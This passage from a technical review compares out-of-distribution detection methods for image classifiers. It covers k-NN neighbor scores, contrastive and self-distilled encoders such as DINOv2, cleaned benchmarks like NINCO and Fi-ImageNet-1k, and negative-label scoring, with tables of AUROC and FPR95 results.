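On Textures, the same perfect detector would accept about 24% of the images, but k-NN on the cross-entropy network accepted only 10.9%. Even if every image it accepted showed a familiar object, it rejected more than half of the images that did. Some of these rejections are understandable, since a close-up of a zebra's stripes looks little like an ordinary photograph of a zebra. But they show that part of k-NN's best result comes from reacting to an image's style rather than its content.

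Bitterwolf and colleagues checked three of the four datasets, and of these the iNaturalist plants provide the cleanest evidence. k-NN accepts 59.8% of the plant images with cross-entropy training and 30.2% with SupCon, compared with 55.0% for the softmax baseline. SupCon still helps on this dataset, but neighbor distance alone shows no advantage over the baseline.

SSD also still fails on ImageNet-O after accounting for the contaminated images, which make up a fifth of the set. If those images score like ordinary ImageNet images, their AUROC is 50%. On the remaining images, SSD's AUROC would then be about 44% and the labeled network's about 82%, a wider gap than on the full set.

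Removing contaminated images can also change the comparison between scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that cleaning Places lowered a vision transformer's FPR95 by 19.6 points with softmax and 26.3 points with Mahalanobis distance. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of cleaning on 11 datasets, using a recent large network and the best of 21 scores for each. The average FPR95 fell from 22.6% on the full datasets to 12.2% on the cleaned samples.

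### Near-OOD tests without the overlap

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to replace the contaminated sets. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and more than half of the classes are species of plants, animals or fungi. They inspected every image themselves, using a classifier's top five predictions as a reminder of what to look for, and discarded any image that was doubtful or showed even part of an object from an ImageNet class.

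The hardest classes in NINCO have close relatives in ImageNet. A vision transformer with a Mahalanobis score, the best detector in the NINCO study, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, often as bagels. A similar network trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of the seals correctly, so it is possible to tell them apart. A detector trained without that class is much less likely to learn the difference.

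Contamination in SSB-hard might partly explain k-NN's poor near-OOD average in OpenOOD v1.5, since SSB-hard makes up half of that average. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because k-NN also did poorly on NINCO. There, k-NN did much worse than softmax on one vision transformer and brought no consistent improvement across the networks Bitterwolf and colleagues tested. Scoring an image by its cosine similarity to the average embedding of each class worked better, and improved on softmax fairly consistently.

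Rozumnyi and colleagues made a harder test from ImageNet's labeling errors. A recent effort to relabel the 50,000 validation images had left 2,597 without a clear ImageNet class. Two annotators examined each of these using AI descriptions and reverse image searches, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They kept 655 images that they could confidently assign to something outside ImageNet's thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labeled an electric ray.

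The results below are for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. Relative Mahalanobis++ combines Müller and Hein's normalization with Ren and colleagues' background distance.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 54.1% | 91.5% |
| Similarity to the class averages | 66.5% | 86.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 70.4% | 82.3% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 71.8% | 85.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 74.2% | 80.2% |

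All of these scores do badly, and k-NN is barely better than guessing. The class averages do 12 points better using the same embeddings, so the embeddings contain useful information that k-NN doesn't use. This is probably because distances between individual photographs also reflect their backgrounds, lighting and poses, and averaging a class removes much of this variation.

The 54.1% may exaggerate the problem. Capping large values in the embedding worked well on the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5, but here it gave an AUROC of only 54.5%, so the way this network was trained may have hurt several scores, including k-NN. The images are also unusually confusing, since they were close enough to a familiar class to pass ImageNet's original human checks.

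The novel images have the major advantage of coming from the same collection as the familiar ones, so a detector can't separate them by differences between collections, such as photographic style. Detectors do react to such differences. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted images, drawings and other unusual versions of the familiar classes to the ID test set, the softmax baseline's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. They found that most detectors lost more than ten points in this test because the detectors tended to reject familiar objects that looked different.

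### Adding confidence or a memory of outliers

One way to improve k-NN is to combine it with the classifier's confidence. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) multiplies a confidence score by the image's similarity to its nearest training images. For example, a novel texture might get a high confidence of 12 but a similarity of 0.3, for a score of 3.6. A familiar image with a confidence of 8 and a similarity of 0.7 scores 5.6 and correctly ranks as more familiar. The aim is to correct the classifier's overconfidence on far-OOD images while keeping its ability to make fine distinctions.

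In Rozumnyi and colleagues' test, this raised the ResNet-50's AUROC from 54.1% with k-NN alone to 71.6%. The method normally measures confidence with the energy score, which is computed from all the logits. That score reached 71.5% by itself, so the neighbors added almost nothing on this network. Across eight networks, the combined method always beat k-NN alone, but it beat the energy score alone on only five, by up to 12 points, and did worse on the other three.

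*OODD* describes a detector that builds up a collection of suspected outliers while it is in use. It keeps the embeddings of the test images that look most novel so far, and replaces them when more extreme ones arrive. On ImageNet the collection has room for 2,048 of these, plus 128 permanent entries made from uninformative crops of training images. The score of a new embedding z is

S = cos(z, its K-th nearest familiar embedding) − cos(z, its fifth nearest suspected outlier),

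with K set to 100 on ImageNet, and a high score means that the image looks familiar. Suppose two images both have a similarity of 0.7 to the familiar embeddings, so that k-NN can't separate them. If their similarities to the suspected outliers are 0.4 and 0.8, they score 0.3 and −0.1, and the second now looks more novel.

The method also selects the familiar embeddings by classifier confidence. It takes four random crops of each training image, keeps the crop with the highest confidence, and then keeps the more confident half of each class. This selection and a faster way of computing similarities made scoring about three times as fast as ordinary k-NN. The table gives AUROC in percent.

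| Training data | Near, k-NN | Near, OODD | Far, k-NN | Far, OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 95.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | 71.1 | 72.7 | 90.2 | 93.8 |

On ImageNet-200, the near-OOD result rises above the softmax baseline's 83.3%. In an ablation, almost all of that gain came from the collected outliers, which alone brought the AUROC to 85.7%, while better selection of the familiar embeddings brought it to only 81.7%. On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD result improves by 1.6 points but remains below the softmax baseline's 76.0%, and FPR95 worsens slightly, from 70.9% to 71.4%. This is probably because the detector relies on its initial neighbor score to find outliers, and that score misses many of the near-OOD images it would need to collect.

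These results come from test sets with thousands of novel images, which give the detector plenty of outliers to collect. Like the few-shot version of SSD, it learns from outliers in the test set, but it isn't told which images they are. In a system that rarely meets novel images, most of the 2,048 places in the collection would hold unusual ID images instead. That could make detection worse, as happened on ImageNet-200 when a very large collection began to fill with ID images.

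## Neighbor scores on large pretrained encoders

Most of the detectors so far use an encoder trained on the in-distribution (ID) images. It takes less compute to download an encoder already trained on a much larger collection and use it unchanged. Contrastive training on the ID data is worthwhile only if it gives better results than the downloaded encoder.

### Neighbor distance with no training

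The detector that Bergman and colleagues proposed in 2020 takes this approach, using the two nearest neighbors and a 101-layer ResNet trained to classify ImageNet. It reached an AUROC of 92.5% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 90.1% for the best competitor in their comparison, a network that learns from the ID images to recognize rotations and shifts. The gap was much wider on other datasets.

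| One-class dataset | Rotations and shifts | Pretrained k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 65.9 | 93.9 |
| Birds | 64.4 | 95.2 |
| Cats and dogs | 88.5 | 97.5 |
| Aerial photographs | 83.2 | 92.2 |
| White blood cells | 60.5 | 82.9 |

The flower dataset has ten training images per class, far too few to train a network from scratch. Aerial and microscope images are again poorly suited to a rotation task. They also look nothing like typical ImageNet photographs, so the pretrained features are useful even for images very different from those they were trained on.

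These results are better evidence for the quality of the embeddings than for the value of nearest-neighbor scoring. When Bergman and colleagues replaced the 5,000 stored embeddings of a CIFAR-10 class with their average, the AUROC fell only from 92.5% to 91.9%. If a class forms one compact group, the distance to its center is nearly as informative as the distance to its nearest members. Neighbors should matter more when the ID data form several groups, but detection was much harder in that setting, with an AUROC of 71.7% when nine unlabeled CIFAR-10 classes were the ID data and the tenth was the novel class.

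### Why ordinary contrastive fine-tuning does damage

In *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, Reiss and Hoshen (2021) tried to improve the downloaded network by training it further on the ID images with the SimCLR loss, but found that the features quickly got worse.

Reiss and Hoshen attribute the damage to where the embeddings start. A network trained on ImageNet already puts all airplanes in a small region of the sphere. Because their embeddings start out nearly parallel, the SimCLR loss has to push different airplanes far apart. They found that during training, the average similarity between different airplanes fell toward zero, but the similarity between two views of the same airplane did not rise. Once airplanes are spread over the whole sphere, a novel image is likely to land near one of them, as Sohn and colleagues feared. Changing the temperature did not prevent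 the damage.

A network that starts from random weights has no useful arrangement to destroy, which may be why the same loss works tolerably well in one-class training from scratch.

### Measuring angles from the center

Reiss and Hoshen's remedy is to measure angles from the middle of the ID data instead of the middle of the sphere. Before fine-tuning, they compute the average c of the normalized ID embeddings and keep it fixed. They then apply the SimCLR loss to

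u = z/‖z‖ − c,

where z is the embedding of a view. Suppose two airplanes lie 10 degrees either side of the horizontal axis.

| | Airplane A | Airplane B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized embedding | (0.985, 0.174) | (0.985, −0.174) | 0.94 |
| After subtracting c = (0.985, 0) | (0, 0.174) | (0, −0.174) | −1 |

The embeddings of the two airplanes point in almost the same direction from the origin, so the ordinary loss pushes them apart strongly. They already point in opposite directions from c, so the new loss can fall only by bringing the two views of each airplane closer together. The new loss also ignores an embedding's distance from c, so spreading the group out does not lower it.

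For their main experiments, Reiss and Hoshen fine-tuned the last two blocks of a 152-layer ResNet for 25 passes through the data. They scored each image by its cosine distance to the two nearest training images. The table shows what each step added on one-class CIFAR-10.

| Training and score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, raw distances | 92.5 |
| No fine-tuning, normalized embeddings | 95.8 |
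| Fine-tuned to reduce the angle to the center | 96.8 |
| Fine-tuned with the mean-shifted loss | 97.2 |
| Both losses | 97.5 |

Normalization accounts for 3.3 of the 4.7 points between the first row and the mean-shifted loss, and it requires no training. The mean-shifted loss adds the other 1.4 points, but a non-contrastive loss that simply pulls features toward their center adds 1.0, so the contrastive loss gains only 0.4 points over the simpler one on this test.

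It made a bigger difference with nine unlabeled classes as the ID data. The AUROC was 76.2% with raw distances, 80.4% after normalization and 85.3% after mean-shifted fine-tuning. The pull toward the center lowered the AUROC to 78.0%, presumably because nine classes don't share a meaningful center.

The mean-shifted loss still ruins the features if training goes on too long, though more slowly than the alternatives. Reiss and Hoshen found that stopping after about 25 passes came close to the best result. Someone without novel images can't watch for the decline and has to trust that a stopping point chosen on CIFAR-10 also suits their data.

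Fine-tuning cannot always separate the embeddings of images that look nearly alike. *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021) applied the mean-shifted loss and the pull toward the center to images of children's ears. Normal and abnormal ears look so similar that their embeddings stayed close together after training.

### CSI and the value of the extra data

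CSI trains only on the ID images, while the mean-shifted method starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photographs. Reiss and Hoshen compared the two on the same one-class tests (AUROC in percent).

| Dataset | CSI | Mean-shifted, ResNet-18 | Mean-shifted, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 89.6 | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| Cats and dogs | 86.3 | 98.4 | 99.3 |
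| CIFAR-10, 200 training images | 81.3 | 93.1 | 96.5 |
| Aerial photographs | 78.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| Factory products | 63.6 | 85.0 | 87.2 |

On the full CIFAR-10, with networks of the same size, the extra data improve results by only half a point. But a large network can help more when it starts from pretrained weights, whereas CSI stayed at 94.3% with 18, 50 or 152 layers.

The big differences are on small datasets, where CSI has too little to learn from, and on aerial photographs, where its rotated negatives make little sense. Another likely cause of the result for cats and dogs is that ImageNet has classes for both animals, so the pretrained network had already learned from labels to tell the ID class from the novel one.

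*Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (2021) replaces the ImageNet-trained encoder with CLIP for tests on ImageNet-30, because ImageNet's labels include the exact classes in the test. CLIP's training captions probably mention many of the same objects, so CLIP may still have been exposed to the test classes even though it wasn't trained on those exact labels.

CSI also got worse with pretraining. When Reiss and Hoshen started it from ImageNet weights, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.3% to 89.5%. They attribute the drop to the rotation task, because CSI relies on the network recognizing the orientation of familiar objects better than that of novel ones, and a pretrained network can do both almost equally well. But CSI also uses the kind of contrastive loss that damaged pretrained features in their other experiment, so the rotation task may not be the only cause.

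### DINOv2 and self-distillation

When ImageNet is the ID data, a general encoder has to be trained on a larger collection. DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) is one such encoder, trained without labels on 142 million images. Its training method is self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher.

The student and the teacher receive different crops of one photograph. Each gives the photograph a score for every one of a set of learned prototypes, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The student minimizes

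L = −Σ p_t log p_s,

where p_t and p_s are the teacher's and student's probabilities and the sum runs over the prototypes. With three prototypes, suppose the teacher gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The loss is 0.73, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.64 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

This formula uses views of only one image, whereas the SimCLR loss compares each view with every other image in the batch. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and a centering step balances the teacher's outputs to prevent the two networks from matching by producing the same output for every image. A similar loss trains the student to match the teacher on patches that only the teacher receives.

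DINOv2 does have one term that pushes images apart:

L_spread = −(1/n) Σ log d_i,

where d_i is the distance from normalized embedding i to its nearest neighbor in a batch of n. This is reminiscent of a contrastive loss at a very low temperature, which also concentrates on the nearest negative. In DINOv2 it is an addition to the matching losses, so calling the whole method contrastive would be misleading.

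### Frozen DINOv2 on ImageNet

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several large encoders, all vision transformers of the same size, without fine-tuning them. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, DINOv2 with k-NN had the lowest average FPR95 on the usual four novel datasets, at 29.3%. SigLIP, which was trained on images and captions, had an FPR95 of 54.2% even with the best of four scores.

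The next table compares DINOv2 with the ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues trained on ImageNet with SupCon. All three columns give FPR95 in percent for k-NN scoring.

| Novel data | SupCon ResNet-50 | DINOv2, frozen | DINOv2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.2 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| SUN | 49.0 | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| Places | 59.2 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Textures | 15.6 | 35.3 | 28.0 |
| Average | 38.5 | 29.3 | 28.3 |

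Frozen DINOv2 is nine points better on average, without any contrastive training on the ID data. The most convincing improvement is on the iNaturalist plants, which were the least contaminated with familiar objects. The Places figure is harder to interpret, because so many of those images contain familiar objects that a detector accepting only 42.8% of the set must be rejecting many images with familiar objects in them. On Textures, however, DINOv2 accepts more than twice as many images as the SupCon network.

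This is a reasonable case for building a detector on the downloaded encoder. It doesn't show that self-distillation is a better objective than SupCon, because DINOv2 also has a different architecture and was trained on about a hundred times as many images.

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet with cross-entropy changed its overall performance little. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that it got worse on three of the four datasets, but two of those losses are only half a point, and a large improvement on Textures made the average FPR95 slightly better. The average AUROC fell slightly, from 92.7% to 92.2%.

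Zhao and colleagues did much better with more elaborate fine-tuning, which lowered the average FPR95 to 17.0%. They divided the thousand classes into groups of similar ones, trained a separate copy of the network's last block for each group, and blended training images according to how hard each class was. So training on the ID data can still help a strong encoder. Neither kind of fine-tuning used SupCon, so they don't test whether supervised contrastive fine-tuning would help DINOv2.

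### When pretraining includes the novel classes

The DINOv2 training data include ImageNet-22k, also called ImageNet-21K, the source of the novel images in ImageNet-O and SSB-hard. DINOv2 may therefore have trained on many of the classes counted as novel in these tests, and perhaps on some of the same photographs. Oquab and colleagues removed near-duplicates of their benchmarks' test images from the web images they collected, but other photographs of the same kinds of object remain.

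Whether this is a flaw in the test depends on what the detector is for. An app that identifies garden birds needs to reject birds outside its list, and it can legitimately use an encoder trained on images of most of the world's bird species, because that training doesn't include which species are on the list. But a good score on ImageNet-O is little evidence of how well a detector would catch something nobody has photographed before. Measuring the effect would require retraining DINOv2 without the novel classes.

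Another result from the same comparison is hard to accept as it stands. Zhao and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 with k-NN on ImageNet-O and NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on a version of DINOv2 about ten times larger, and the best score for each dataset gave 30.6% on ImageNet-O and 29.3% on NINCO. Small differences in the test data are unlikely to explain why the smaller network's rate is about a third of the larger one's.

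A test on another collection better supports DINOv2 on near-OOD images. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 random classes from OpenImages as the ID data and closely related classes as the novel data. With k-NN, DINOv2 accepted 17.2% of the novel images as ID, compared with 33.2% for a network pretrained on ImageNet. The best CLIP-based detector accepted 29.9%.

### Eight encoders on ImageNet's mislabeled images

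The hardest test so far is Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues' set of mislabeled ImageNet images. Besides the ResNet-50, they tested seven stronger networks, including DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.7 billion images. They froze both DINO models and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. The others are classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

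| Network | k-NN | Softmax | Class averages | Relative Mahalanobis++ | Best of 21 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.5 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 85.5 | 78.0 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| ViT-B | 83.5 | 78.3 | 78.5 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.4 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 78.6 | 77.3 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| DINOv2-g | 76.0 | 79.1 | 70.7 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
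| EVA02-L | 75.3 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 84.0 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 64.4 | 64.4 |

Even the best combination, DINOv3 with relative Mahalanobis++, accepts almost two-thirds of the novel images. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version has the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight networks. With only 655 images, each figure has a standard error of up to two percentage points, so the order of the best few scores is uncertain.

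k-NN does worse than maximum softmax probability on each of the eight networks except DINOv2, and relative Mahalanobis++ beats k-NN on all eight by 6.5 to 19.6 points.

A larger encoder doesn't fix this. The k-NN score accepts more novel images with DINOv3 than with DINOv2, although scoring by similarity to the class averages works better. On DINOv3, averaging the training embeddings of each class lowers FPR95 from 84.0% to 67.5%. Averaging probably helps for the same reason as on the ResNet-50, by removing irrelevant detail, and an encoder trained without labels may retain more of that detail.

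The performance of the Gaussian scores also depends on how they are computed. On the same DINOv3 embeddings, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepts 93.0% of the novel images, worse than k-NN. Normalizing the embeddings lowers this to 74.8%, and also subtracting the background distance lowers it to 64.4%. These scores have an advantage over k-NN because they use the class labels of the training images, so we can't tell from this comparison which score is best when the ID data have no labels.

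Broader pretraining helps, but overlap with the novel test categories may again be part of the reason. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven pairs of classifiers with matching designs, one pretrained on ImageNet-21K and the other trained only on ImageNet-1K. With the best score taken for each classifier, pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered FPR95 in every pair, by 4.7 points on average. ImageNet-21K labels thousands of additional categories, which may include some of the 522 kinds of novel object in the test.

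### Information in earlier layers

If the final embedding mixes useful and useless information, earlier layers might help. This idea is old in anomaly detection. *PANDA* (2020) describes a method that locates defects by combining features from the first three blocks of a ResNet and computing a k-NN distance for each pixel.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested the layers of seven types of modern encoder on whole images. The final layer was usually the best single choice, but averaging the scores from several layers helped CLIP considerably. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, averaging lowered one CLIP model's mean FPR95 on the usual four datasets from 42.3% to 30.7%, though the result on SUN got worse. Averaging helped DINOv2 less reliably.

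These experiments scored images by class probabilities, so they don't show whether k-NN would gain too. Their method for choosing layers picks the combination that gives ID images the most concentrated scores. This requires no novel images, but it would also favor a combination that gave nearly the same score to every image, familiar or novel.

### Supplying the names of the novel classes

Encoders trained on images and text offer a direct way to test whether the embedding contains the missing information. They put photographs and written labels in the same space, so a detector can compare an image with the names of novel objects as well as familiar ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues used the score

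S = A / (A + B),

where A is the sum of exp(s/0.01) over the thousand ImageNet names, B is the same sum over a list of "negative" names, and s is the cosine similarity between the image and a name. A low score indicates novelty.

Suppose the image of the Denison barb, the fish mislabeled as an electric ray, has a similarity of 0.12 to "electric ray" and 0.14 to "Denison barb", and that all other names contribute almost nothing. The score is then 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, so the fish looks novel. Without "Denison barb" on the negative list, the score would be close to 100%.

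The results depend heavily on the list. The table shows FPR95 in percent for SigLIP2-g, the strongest encoder in this test, and the average FPR95 over eight encoders.

| Negative names | SigLIP2-g | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None, best ordinary score | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| From a general dictionary | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Lookalikes suggested by a language model | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| The correct names of the novel objects | 6.0 | 13.8 |

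With the correct names, SigLIP2-g accepts only 6% of the novel images. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the embeddings are good enough and that the difficulty is finding the right negative names. The result does show that the encoder can distinguish these images.

This experiment offers only limited support for k-NN, because supplying the correct names turns novelty detection into ordinary recognition. The detector only has to choose the name that best fits a fish, rather than detect that the fish is unfamiliar. The encoder can do this because it learned many of these names in training. The experiment also used different encoders from the k-NN tests, so it doesn't prove that the DINOv3 embeddings contain equally clear information.

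The negative names provide an estimate of where novel images will fall, which a neighbor distance doesn't. But a list that suits one kind of novelty can fail on another. The suggested lookalikes work best on the mislabeled ImageNet images, yet on iNaturalist plants their average FPR95 is 40.4%, compared with 1.2% for the dictionary.
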